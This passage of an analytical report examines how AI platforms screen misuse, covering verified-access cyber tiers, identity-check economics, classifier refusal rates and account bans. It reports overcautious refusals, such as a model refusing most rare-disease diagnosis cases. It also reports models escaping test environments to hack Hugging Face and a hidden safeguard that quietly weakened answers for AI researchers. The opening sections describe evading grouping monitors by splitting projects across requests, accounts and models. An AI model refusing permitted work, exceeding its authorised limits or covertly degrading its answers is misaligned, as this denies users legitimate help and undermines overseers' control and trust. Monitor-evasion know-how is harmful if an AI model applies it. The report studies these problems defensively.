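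Malicious users can also make their requests look less alike. Six testers attacked the grouping monitor for two months and found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter a project across several groups. The designers responded by comparing each new request with several related groups. The testers also unexpectedly helped the monitor, because people who write jailbreaks tend to reuse them across accounts.

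### Users who turn to other models

A malicious user may need the platform for only part of a project. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that users can send the hard but harmless-looking parts to a strong model and the easy but openly harmful parts to a weak one without safeguards. The strong model can therefore contribute to a harmful project even when its own safeguards work as intended.

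In the test of the grouping monitor, a freely available model solved none of a set of difficult security exercises alone. It solved 37–40% when it directed a stronger model that saw only fragments of each exercise.

Users can also divide a project among several companies. If a user splits 100 harmful queries equally among four companies, each sees 25 and has a 72% chance of catching the user at the 5% detection rate per query. If one company bans the user, the other three remain available unless the companies share what they know, as they have begun to do with information about copying.

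None of these measures helps against a model that people can download and run themselves, as Greenblatt acknowledges. In the fraud study, models that had lost their safeguards through further training gave ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of responses, compared with 5.6% across all models. If such a model can also do the hard parts of a project, a refusal by the platform prevents little harm. Because refusals also hinder honest users, the platform then needs stronger evidence against a user to justify refusing.

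## Verified access to cybersecurity capabilities

Under verified access, users who prove their identity or profession get wider permissions than other users. OpenAI introduced such a programme for security professionals in February 2026. Their work involves many dual-use requests, which serve a legitimate or harmful purpose depending on who makes them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to find vulnerabilities in code. The code's owner would use the answer to fix them, while a criminal would use it to break in.

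### How the programme grew

Trusted Access for Cyber began as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and had added classifiers to detect suspicious activity. These restrictions also affected honest developers. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, users whose accounts had lost access to the model could regain it by joining the programme. OpenAI hoped very few users would need to, and planned to replace most checks on whole accounts with checks on individual requests.

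In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion of the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with several tiers of access. Members of the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse a compiled program without its source code.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the models' responses to the same requests, including one for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. GPT-5.5 refused an ordinary user and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a verified user, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. It declined when the verified user asked it to run the exploit against a live address,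 but GPT-5.5-Cyber complied and took control of a test server. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, so it refused fewer requests but was not much more capable than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI also launched Daybreak, a set of security products, in May. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* contrasts it with Anthropic's Mythos, a model that few customers could use. Trusted Access for Cyber became Daybreak's system for granting access. Since August, it has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, above the standard service.

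### What applicants must show and what they get

Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. They must also register a physical security key.

Organisations applying for access describe their security work and say which accounts they will use. The person who applies must pass a government ID check and supply basic business information. Red requires stronger verification, and GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, requires a further approval. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general, which tests usefulness rather than honesty.

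The table shows the tiers as OpenAI describes them.

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Models that refuse less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Secure programming, code review, patching | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, vulnerability research | The Blue models, GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and, with separate approval, GPT-6 Cyber |

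Blue users in an organisation that has Red approval also get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models. Approval takes effect only after the organisation enables Daybreak for particular staff or projects. On the newer models, each user must also switch it on for a request.

The difference between the tiers is large for the most dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue made little difference because it removes the filters around the model but not the refusals the model learned in training. It probably helps more with routine defensive work, which this test did not cover. The test also does not measure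 security, since it counts completed requests regardless of who might send them.

Other organisations can benefit through an approved security company. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners such as Accenture and Cisco, which use the models for their customers without giving them direct access. Each customer and partner agree on what the partner may test, so the partner knows more about the target than OpenAI could learn from a query.

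### Monitoring, data retention and missing figures

Some business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI deletes their queries and answers after processing them. Daybreak does not include this by default. Deleting this data makes question splitting harder to detect, because the evidence is spread over many requests. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the safety checks that worked under this arrangement judged each interaction separately.

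OpenAI's solution is Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August. The system looks for signs of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Organisations must set up the system before they can use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

Individual members objected in the autumn when OpenAI told them that it would use their Blue sessions to improve its models, including the safeguards, even if they had opted out of sharing data. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that some feared they would be training a competitor to their businesses. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, then said that members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to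 prevent misuse. This matters to honest users because a session may contain details of a client's unpatched flaws, and losing control of those details could do far more harm than an identity check.

The only membership figures are in the April announcement, and they describe a planned expansion rather than a count of members. In its announcements from February to August, OpenAI did not report how many applicants it rejected, how many members it suspended or how many misused their access. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether verified users are less likely to be malicious than other users who ask the same questions. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect the measures to prevent all misuse.

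Anthropic initially required business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, Axios reported in August. It then planned to let companies keep the records on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. In April 2025, Google offered an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini v1, to selected organisations and professionals for research.

### Why an identity check can separate users

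Suppose an honest analyst values access at 100 and pays 5 to verify, mostly in time. The analyst gains 95. A malicious user values access at 1,000 and also pays 5, but faces a penalty of 20,000 if someone traces the misuse. If the chance of this is *t*, the malicious user gains

1,000 − 5 − 20,000*t*

This is negative when *t* is above 4.975%, so a chance of about 5% is enough to deter the malicious user. The check then meets the separation condition, which a flat fee could not do because the malicious user values access ten times as much as the honest user does.

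The identity check is only one of the things that determine *t*. The platform has to notice the misuse, someone has to identify the user, and an authority has to punish them. If the chances of these three steps are 50%, 80% and 25%, *t* is 10% and the malicious user stays away. If the platform kept no records and noticed only 10% of misuse, *t* would fall to 2% and the malicious user would apply, even though the identity check was just as good.

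The result also depends on how much the user wants access. Someone who values it at 10,000 stays away only if *t* is at least about 50%, and someone who values it at more than 20,005 would seek access even if punishment were certain. A hacker whose government protects them has little reason to worry about the penalty, whatever *t* is.

### Stolen identities and stolen accounts

A malicious user can reduce *t* by applying under someone else's name. Suppose a stolen identity costs 50 and reduces *t* from 10% to 2%, because investigators find the victim first. The expected penalty falls from 2,000 to 400. The price of the identity and the cost of verifying bring the total to 455, leaving a gain of 545.

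The platform can respond by rejecting more stolen identities. Each attempt costs the malicious user 55, so if the platform rejects 80% of them, the user needs five attempts on average, at a cost of 275. The total is then 675, still less than 1,000. To make this unprofitable, the platform would have to reject about 91% of stolen identities, and do so without rejecting many honest users.

An attacker who takes over a verified account avoids the identity check. With an expected penalty of 400, this is worthwhile for the attacker if the account costs less than 600. A physical security key makes accounts harder to steal because it works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page collects nothing the attacker can reuse. But malware on a member's computer may be able to use the account after the member has signed in.

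Organisations often connect through API keys, which are strings of text that a program sends with each request. Because a thief can easily copy a key, OpenAI restricts the internet addresses that can send requests to GPT-6 Cyber. A thief would then also need to get into the organisation's network to use the key.

These measures have become stricter. In June, OpenAI began requiring Advanced Account Security from individuals who used its most permissive models. By October, all individual members needed a hardware key. This suggests OpenAI takes account theft seriously, but it does not show how often theft happens or how much the keys have reduced it.

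### Who pays under the indemnity clause

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* requires an organisation to cover the cost of third parties' claims against OpenAI if anyone uses the organisation's credentials in breach of the terms. The usual limits on the organisation's liability do not apply. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to accept such a clause.

Suppose misuse leads to a claim of 20,000 on top of the 20,000 penalty. A malicious company would lose 40,000 if traced, so a 2.5% chance of being traced is enough to deter it. An honest company that keeps to the terms pays nothing. The clause works well as a screen because its cost depends mainly on what users do with their access.

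An honest company can still be liable, because customers are responsible for everything that happens under their credentials. For example, a company might value access at 100, pay 5 for verification, and owe 20,000 if someone steals and misuses its credentials. If the chance of that is 0.1%, the expected liability is 20 and the company still gains 75 by joining. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected liability is 100 and the company is better off not joining. The thief owes nothing under the agreement because they didn't sign it. A malicious user can also apply through a shell company that has no money to pay a claim.

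The clause gives honest companies a good reason to limit access among their own staff. If one employee in 10,000 would misuse the model, a company that gives access to 1,000 employees has about a 10% chance of including at least one such person. With 50 employees, the chance is 0.5%. An insider uses an account in their own name, so the threat of being traced should deter them more than it deters a thief. It is less of a deterrent to an insider who controls the company's logs or can use a colleague's computer.

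### Identity as missing context

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, a 2025 paper, argues that a user's identity supplies context that a query lacks. The bound on detectors supports this, because a filter based only on a query's text cannot distinguish between users who send the same query. Adding identity to the filter's inputs can improve on this.

Verified identity also helps against question splitting, because a platform that knows several accounts belong to one person can read their queries together. Sun and colleagues found that a platform unable to link accounts could stop split projects only by refusing many honest requests. If each person could have only one verified account, malicious users would need a new identity each time they started over.

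Suppose 2% of the people who ask for a working exploit are malicious. Refusing an honest user does harm of 10, and refusing a malicious one prevents harm of 1,000. By the earlier rule, the platform should refuse if the posterior probability that a user is malicious exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1%. Since 2% is above that threshold, it refuses everyone. If verification keeps out 90% of malicious users and 10% of honest ones, the malicious share among those who remain falls to about 0.23%, so the platform can answer them all.

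This also explains why a platform might need several tiers. If running the exploit against a live system could do harm of 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%, so a malicious share of 0.23% is too high. The platform would need a check that kept out about 96% of malicious users.

Verifying a user's identity does not show which systems they may test, however. A real security tester could still attack a company that has not hired them. In the May example, the request to attack a live address did not show who owned the address. The platform could ask users to prove that they control the target, for instance by placing a code on the website, but this would not work for every kind of system.

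Even an authorized user may not be able to keep an agent within the limits of that authorization. Johnson describes an incident in the summer in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and hacked into part of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and code. OpenAI used a simulation of this incident in training GPT-6 Cyber, and its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits researchers set. Verifying the user does not prevent this kind of harm, so the platform has to monitor what the agent does.

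### Judging the request instead of the person

In 2026, the AI security company Irregular proposed a framework for judging requests by their technical content. It weighs the offensive risk of an answer against its defensive benefit and largely discounts stated intent, which is unreliable. Mai and colleagues' experiments support this distrust, because models became more helpful when given an innocent reason, which anyone could invent.

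A rule based on content also serves people who cannot or will not verify. It gives thieves no reason to steal an account, because every account gets the same answers. With tiers, a stolen account can be very valuable. A thief who moved from standard access to GPT-5.6-Cyber would get answers to 95% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, up from 1.5%.

Both approaches fit the same formula. The content of a request determines how much an honest user loses from a refusal and how much harm a malicious one could do, while identity changes the probability that the user is malicious. The values in the table are illustrative, with the malicious share kept at 2% for unverified users and 0.23% for verified ones.

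| Request | Loss if the platform refuses an honest user | Harm if it answers a malicious user | Highest malicious share at which it should answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a published flaw | 5 | 5 | 50% | Answer everyone |
| Write a working exploit | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | Answer verified users |
| Run it against a live system | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | Require a stricter check |
| Write ransomware that spreads by itself | 1 | 100,000 | 0.001% | Refuse |

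A platform can decide the first and last requests from their content alone. Identity matters for the two in between, because a platform that judges only content must either refuse honest testers or help criminals. OpenAI's higher tiers are meant for these two requests. Even in those tiers, OpenAI said in May, its safeguards blocked verified users of GPT-5.5 from actions such as stealing credentials and deploying malware, so it screens by both identity and content.

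The main disagreement is over which evidence is harder to fake. Irregular's objection to stated intent is convincing, but a verified identity is harder to fake than a claim about giving a security talk. Technical content can also mislead, because a user who splits a project across several requests can make each one look mostly defensive. The platform would have to weigh the risks and benefits of the whole project to see the danger.

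OpenAI says it has trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can adjust the model's behaviour for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI can therefore tighten restrictions because of a user's conduct, as well as loosen them for verified users.

### Users with the means to get around every check

Rescorla argued in July 2026 that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical. Such users can steal an account, bribe an employee, set up a company, split a project into harmless-looking requests or use another model. If the platform and others independently blocked each of these routes 80% of the time, a user who tried all five would still succeed about 67% of the time.

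These users may also be the hardest to deter, because they can gain a lot from access and some work for governments that would protect them. One account suggests that even skilled attackers could benefit greatly from a model. The security company SpecterOps, an OpenAI customer, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber finished work in under a day that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose to publish this account, so it may not be typical.

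The campaigns to copy Claude are evidence that well-funded organisations can get past account checks on a large scale. But the copiers could spread their work over ordinary accounts, whereas someone who wants GPT-6 Cyber needs an organisation with two approvals. The campaigns therefore support Rescorla's view of ordinary accounts more than they show that Daybreak Red would fail. A public record of stolen or misused Red accounts would be better evidence about Daybreak Red, but OpenAI's announcements do not include one.

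Rescorla's argument also does not rule out verification. A check may deter a teenager who wants to try an exploit on a school's network, even if it cannot stop a foreign intelligence service. The benefit to honest users alone can also make verification worthwhile. If the platform would otherwise refuse everyone, verified access lets security staff do work they could not do before. The drawback is any additional harm malicious users do with the wider permissions, which could be large if a few sophisticated users do most of the damage.

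### Capable models that need no verification

Malicious users can avoid identity checks if they can download a good enough model. When OpenAI launched the programme, it expected many providers to soon offer models with strong cybersecurity abilities, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In its later action plan, OpenAI also assumes that such capabilities are unlikely to remain with a few companies.

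Suppose access to the platform is worth 1,000 to a malicious user, but an open-weight model already provides 900 of that. The platform's model then adds only 100, so about a 0.5% chance of being traced is enough to keep the user away. The identity check would prevent little harm, because malicious users would still get most of what they wanted from the open-weight model. It would seem to work better than before, though, because almost none of them would apply.

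Honest users would also have less reason to verify. If access is worth 100 to the analyst and the open-weight model provides 96 of that, the platform's model would add only 4, which is less than the 5 the analyst would lose by verifying. The platform would then lose honest users without gaining much security. An analyst who handles confidential data might even prefer the open-weight model, because it can run on the analyst's own computers.

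A lead of a few months over open-weight models could still be valuable if defenders use it to fix flaws. According to Johnson, OpenAI said that GPT-6 had found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and developed exploits for 948 in Linux, and that the owners had patched these vulnerabilities. Someone who later downloads an equally capable model cannot use those flaws against updated systems.

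How much verified access helps depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. Suppose a model restricted to verified users finds 1,000 flaws and defenders fix 150 a month. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after four months, 400 flaws remain, but if it appears after seven months, none do. Real systems take longer to become safe because their owners must also install the patches, and some old devices never receive any. A published patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, which makes unpatched systems easier to attack.

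## What honest users lose through mistaken refusals and suspensions

People who apply for verified access choose to be screened, but most other honest users notice screening only when a platform mistakenly refuses an ordinary question or closes their account. Anthropic has measured its mistaken refusals in some detail, but its published figures on suspensions don't show how many were mistakes.

### Refusals on ordinary traffic

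Anthropic guards Claude with constitutional classifiers, separate models that check queries and answers and block those that could help someone build weapons. It trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product. A later version covered only chemical weapons and had a longer list of permitted topics. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it led to 19 more refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It also increased the computing needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

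Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) present the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A probe that needs little compute examines numbers Claude already computes while answering, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. For a month from December 2025, the system screened live queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any, and it flagged 0.05% of them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added compute and an 87% drop in the refusal rate.

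That drop is from 0.38% of conversations to 0.05% of queries, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If each conversation had five queries, flagging 0.05% of queries could interrupt up to 0.25% of conversations. The two systems also covered different weapons and guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues give live-traffic figures for an older design too, which allow a fairer comparison.

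| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads query and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate fell by about a third, though most of the improvement was in running cost. The final system refuses slightly more queries than the two before it, but it costs much less to run and was the hardest to get past. It refused 0.05% of queries, including any malicious ones it caught, so its false positive rate cannot be much higher. At that rate, an honest user who sends 20 queries a day would expect about one mistaken refusal every 100 days.

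### Who gets refused

Few users encounter mistaken refusals at the average rate. Sharma and colleagues report that their chemical-weapons classifiers increased mistaken refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. A chemist could therefore run into refusals that most other users never saw.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set the model's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls these requests a "safety margin" and says the margin was much larger than for any earlier model. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, but the rate was far higher for biologists because the company had chosen to block almost all biology queries.

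*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which resemble those in US medical licensing exams. It also refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases in RareBench, which asks for likely diagnoses of a patient with a rare disease. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of MedQA and none of RareBench. These three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, so the refused questions were not especially hard.

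When Okonkwo and colleagues removed the clinical role from the RareBench prompt, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 cases. It refused 99.7% of a group made up largely of severe metabolic diseases in children, but only 48.8% of another group, where it mostly answered cases of autoimmune disease in adults. (The paper assigns these rates to the original prompt, but they match the total for the prompt without the role.) A doctor asking about a sick child was therefore more likely to be refused than one asking about an adult.

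Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's own tests. If MedQA refusals fell by the same proportion, the rate would now be about 2.6%. Professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design remained blocked. Kelly, a blogger for the software vendor Waxell, writes that in September Anthropic told programmers to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards.

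Anthropic says its new biology classifier still generally triggers on dangerous requests, so many of the early refusals could have been avoided with more time. The company defends its decision by saying that perfecting the classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In effect, biologists faced mistaken refusals so that other users could have the model sooner.

A stricter model is not always much more secure. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how often three Claude models refused to work with biological sequences, some of them toxins and some harmless.

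| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 refused slightly more requests involving toxins than Opus 4.8, but nearly six times as many involving harmless sequences. Replacing Opus with Sonnet would stop about six more of every hundred toxin requests and turn away 31 more of every hundred harmless ones.

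### Weaker answers, charges and hidden limits

When Fable 5 blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, the user normally gets an answer from a weaker Claude model, with a notice naming that model. The user loses only the difference in quality between the two answers, so under the threshold rule the platform can act on weaker evidence than it would need for a refusal.

Developers who connect through the API get this substitute only if they set it up themselves, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. This probably explains why Okonkwo and colleagues never saw one. The classifiers also check files, search results and Claude's memory of earlier conversations, so text the user did not write can trigger a block.

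Users can also lose money on a refusal, because Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before Claude answers. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text), a blocked request with a 100,000-token document would cost $1. A laboratory would lose thousands of dollars if thousands of such requests were blocked. Anthropic says it chose these categories because they have the fewest false positives.

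Fable 5 also launched with a hidden safeguard that made Claude less effective when it detected requests about developing advanced language models. After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible, as Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. An honest researcher who is refused can take the question elsewhere, but one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may build on it for weeks.

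### Why reversed bans do not reveal the error rate

Anthropic has published counts of banned accounts for every half-year since July 2024, first in *Platform Security* (2025) and then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), updated in January and July 2026. The figures for appeals and reversals in late 2025 are as quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign for users who have lost accounts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
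|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold and its reversals about 25-fold. The faster rise in reversals may mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that its reviewers became more lenient. Each account also counts the same in these figures, whether it is a copier's thousandth fake account or a student's only account.

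The last column depends heavily on who appeals, so it is not the rate of mistaken bans. Suppose a platform with 10 million honest users bans 100,000 accounts, 10,000 of them honest. Only 500 of the honest owners (5%) appeal, along with 2,700 of the malicious ones (3%). Reviewers decide every appeal correctly and restore the 500 honest accounts.

The platform would report that 15.6% of appeals succeeded, while 10% of its bans were mistakes and it banned 0.1% of honest users (its false positive rate). If malicious users stopped appealing, the success rate would rise to 100% even though the platform had made the same mistakes.

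Anthropic's figures allow a similarly wide range of estimates for mistaken bans. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, there were 42,000 mistaken bans in the first half of 2026, or 0.37% of all bans. If only one in 20 appealed, and all of those won, there were 840,000, or 7.4%. Reviewers also make mistakes, so some of the 42,000 restored accounts may belong to malicious users. Reviewing a random sample of bans, appealed or not, would give a better estimate.

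Few banned users probably appeal. Anthropic requires them to log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form, and warns that replies are slower than usual. Someone with a free account may find it easier to switch to another chatbot. Businesses have more reason to appeal, but they can also have more trouble. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an unverified post, describes an organisation whose administrators could no longer see its bills because the ban covered their email addresses. They wondered whether conversations about fertiliser had caused the ban.

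### One login for many products

On 28 November 2026, a developer posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. He had been trying to pass an identity check for Antigravity, Google's coding app, and many readers concluded that they could lose their email by using Google's AI. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Google restored the account within a day. Google called the suspension a mistake, blamed systems that look for hijacked accounts, and said AI use had nothing to do with it.

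*Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google notified a developer that his account appeared to be one of several created to break its rules, perhaps by a bot. The developer later explained that he had left the account unused for a long time and then activated a trial. A hijacker or fraudster might do the same, so a detector could mistake an honest user for one.

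The developer lost only a secondary account, and only briefly. Someone who lost their main account through the same mistake could lose Gmail, stored photos and documents, and the means of resetting passwords on other services. A second developer complained that week that a freeze on his Google Payments account had stopped his advertising income and YouTube earnings. He did not say he had lost his whole Google account, though many people who shared the story took it that way.

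A platform should require more evidence before closing a login that controls more products. Suppose wrongly closing a coding tool does an honest user 20 units of harm and wrongly closing the whole account does 2,000, while either step would prevent 1,000 units of harm if the user were malicious. Under the threshold rule, Google could close the tool when the probability that the user is malicious reaches about 2%, but would need about 67% to close the account. Google says it normally warns people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity and then disables only that service. This policy does not help when the suspicion concerns the login itself, as it did here.

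Google is also letting more people restore accounts with a code sent to their phone, as Dent (2026) reports in *Google is expanding SMS verification to prevent automated account bans*. This should work well against hijackers, who rarely have the owner's phone. It will be less effective against fake accounts, because their operators can get their own phone numbers.

### Lost accounts after a passport check

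In October 2026, several Russian passport holders reported losing their Claude accounts after Anthropic asked them to prove their identity. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), which draws on the news outlet Meduza, describes a paying subscriber in New Zealand on a four-year visa. Claude is available in New Zealand. Others were in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the cause, and its published guidance does not list Russian citizenship as a reason for suspension.

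The timing is suspicious, but another possible explanation is that some accounts that reach the check are already suspected of resale or of use from an unsupported country. There is also no count of the Russian passport holders who passed, so five complaints could mean five failures out of five checks or out of a thousand.

If nationality did play a part, it would be a poor test, because Anthropic bans accounts created in unsupported locations and a passport doesn't show where someone created an account. Many Russians, for example, live abroad. Citizenship is also what Spence calls an index, a trait that applicants can't change, so an honest user could do nothing to look less suspicious.

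On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. All honest users of both models lost access, and Anthropic didn't restore Fable 5 until 1 July.

### Warnings, reasons and appeals

A warning does an honest user almost no harm and gives them a chance to explain or change what they are doing. It also gives a malicious user time to finish, so it suits minor violations better than dangerous ones. In February 2026, Google restricted Antigravity users who had connected their accounts to other companies' coding tools. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Google readmitted them all after complaints and promised clear steps for restoring access in future. Many of these users might have stopped if Google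 had warned them first.

Anthropic sends warnings too, and it lets banned users export their data, although it may limit what they can take. Offering exports takes little effort and reduces the damage from a mistaken ban, because users who keep their conversations can continue their work elsewhere.

Giving reasons is more contentious. Platforms fear that malicious users would learn the rule from detailed reasons, much as a learner can use a refusal to help locate a decision boundary. Sharma and colleagues left out some details to protect their classifiers. The concern is justified for exact thresholds. If a platform told users that it suspends any card shared by more than 20 accounts, a copier would put 20 accounts on each card.

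A general reason reveals much less. Google told the developer that it suspected linked accounts and a bot, which an honest owner can dispute. Anthropic reportedly told a user in Georgia only that "a large number of signals" broke its policy, which left the user nothing specific to dispute. A copier with 5,000 accounts can learn a good deal by comparing which ones stay open, so vague messages mostly keep information from people with a single account.

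The same message, which nobody has authenticated, said that staff had reviewed the signals to confirm the system's findings. A human review helps little if the reviewer has only the data the detector used, because an innocent pattern that the detector wrongly flagged may also mislead the reviewer. The reviewer needs new evidence, such as an employer's letter or the user's explanation.

Reviewing appeals takes staff. If each of the 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 had taken ten minutes, reviewing them all would have taken about 66,000 hours, or 66 people working 1,000 hours each. That seems affordable for a large AI company, though a small platform with similar problems might struggle. Without enough reviewers, users depend on attracting attention. Most suspended users have only the appeal form, but millions of people saw the Google developer's post, and an employee of Google DeepMind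 publicly promised a fix.

### What stored queries and identity documents expose

Honest users also lose some privacy to screening, even if the platform never mistakes them for malicious ones. Under the 30-day retention that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5, someone who sends 20 queries a day has about 600 in storage at any time, and these may include medical symptoms or unreleased code. Anthropic says it logs every time staff look at the data and does not train on it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* raises the possibility that governments could also see it.

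Deleting all traffic immediately would have drawbacks for honest users too. Anthropic uses stored traffic to find false positives, among other things, and a reviewer who cannot see what a user asked has little basis for reversing a ban.

Identity documents carry a different risk because people cannot replace a face as they can a password. According to Tech Times UK, Persona, an outside company, collects and holds Claude users' identity documents and selfies, and Anthropic can view them when it reviews appeals. Someone who stole both these records and the stored queries could link users' names to questions they had thought were private.

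Some honest users cannot pass an identity check. Anthropic asks for a physical, government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. These requirements exclude people whose only passport has expired, refugees who fled without papers, and anyone without a working camera. A deposit like the one Crapis and Buterin propose would not require documents, but it would exclude people without spare money.

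Other users have the documents but have good reason not to send them. A dissident who asks Claude about censorship may be in danger if a record links those questions to a passport. The check can harm the dissident more than the malicious user it is meant to stop, who can submit a stolen passport and expose only its owner.
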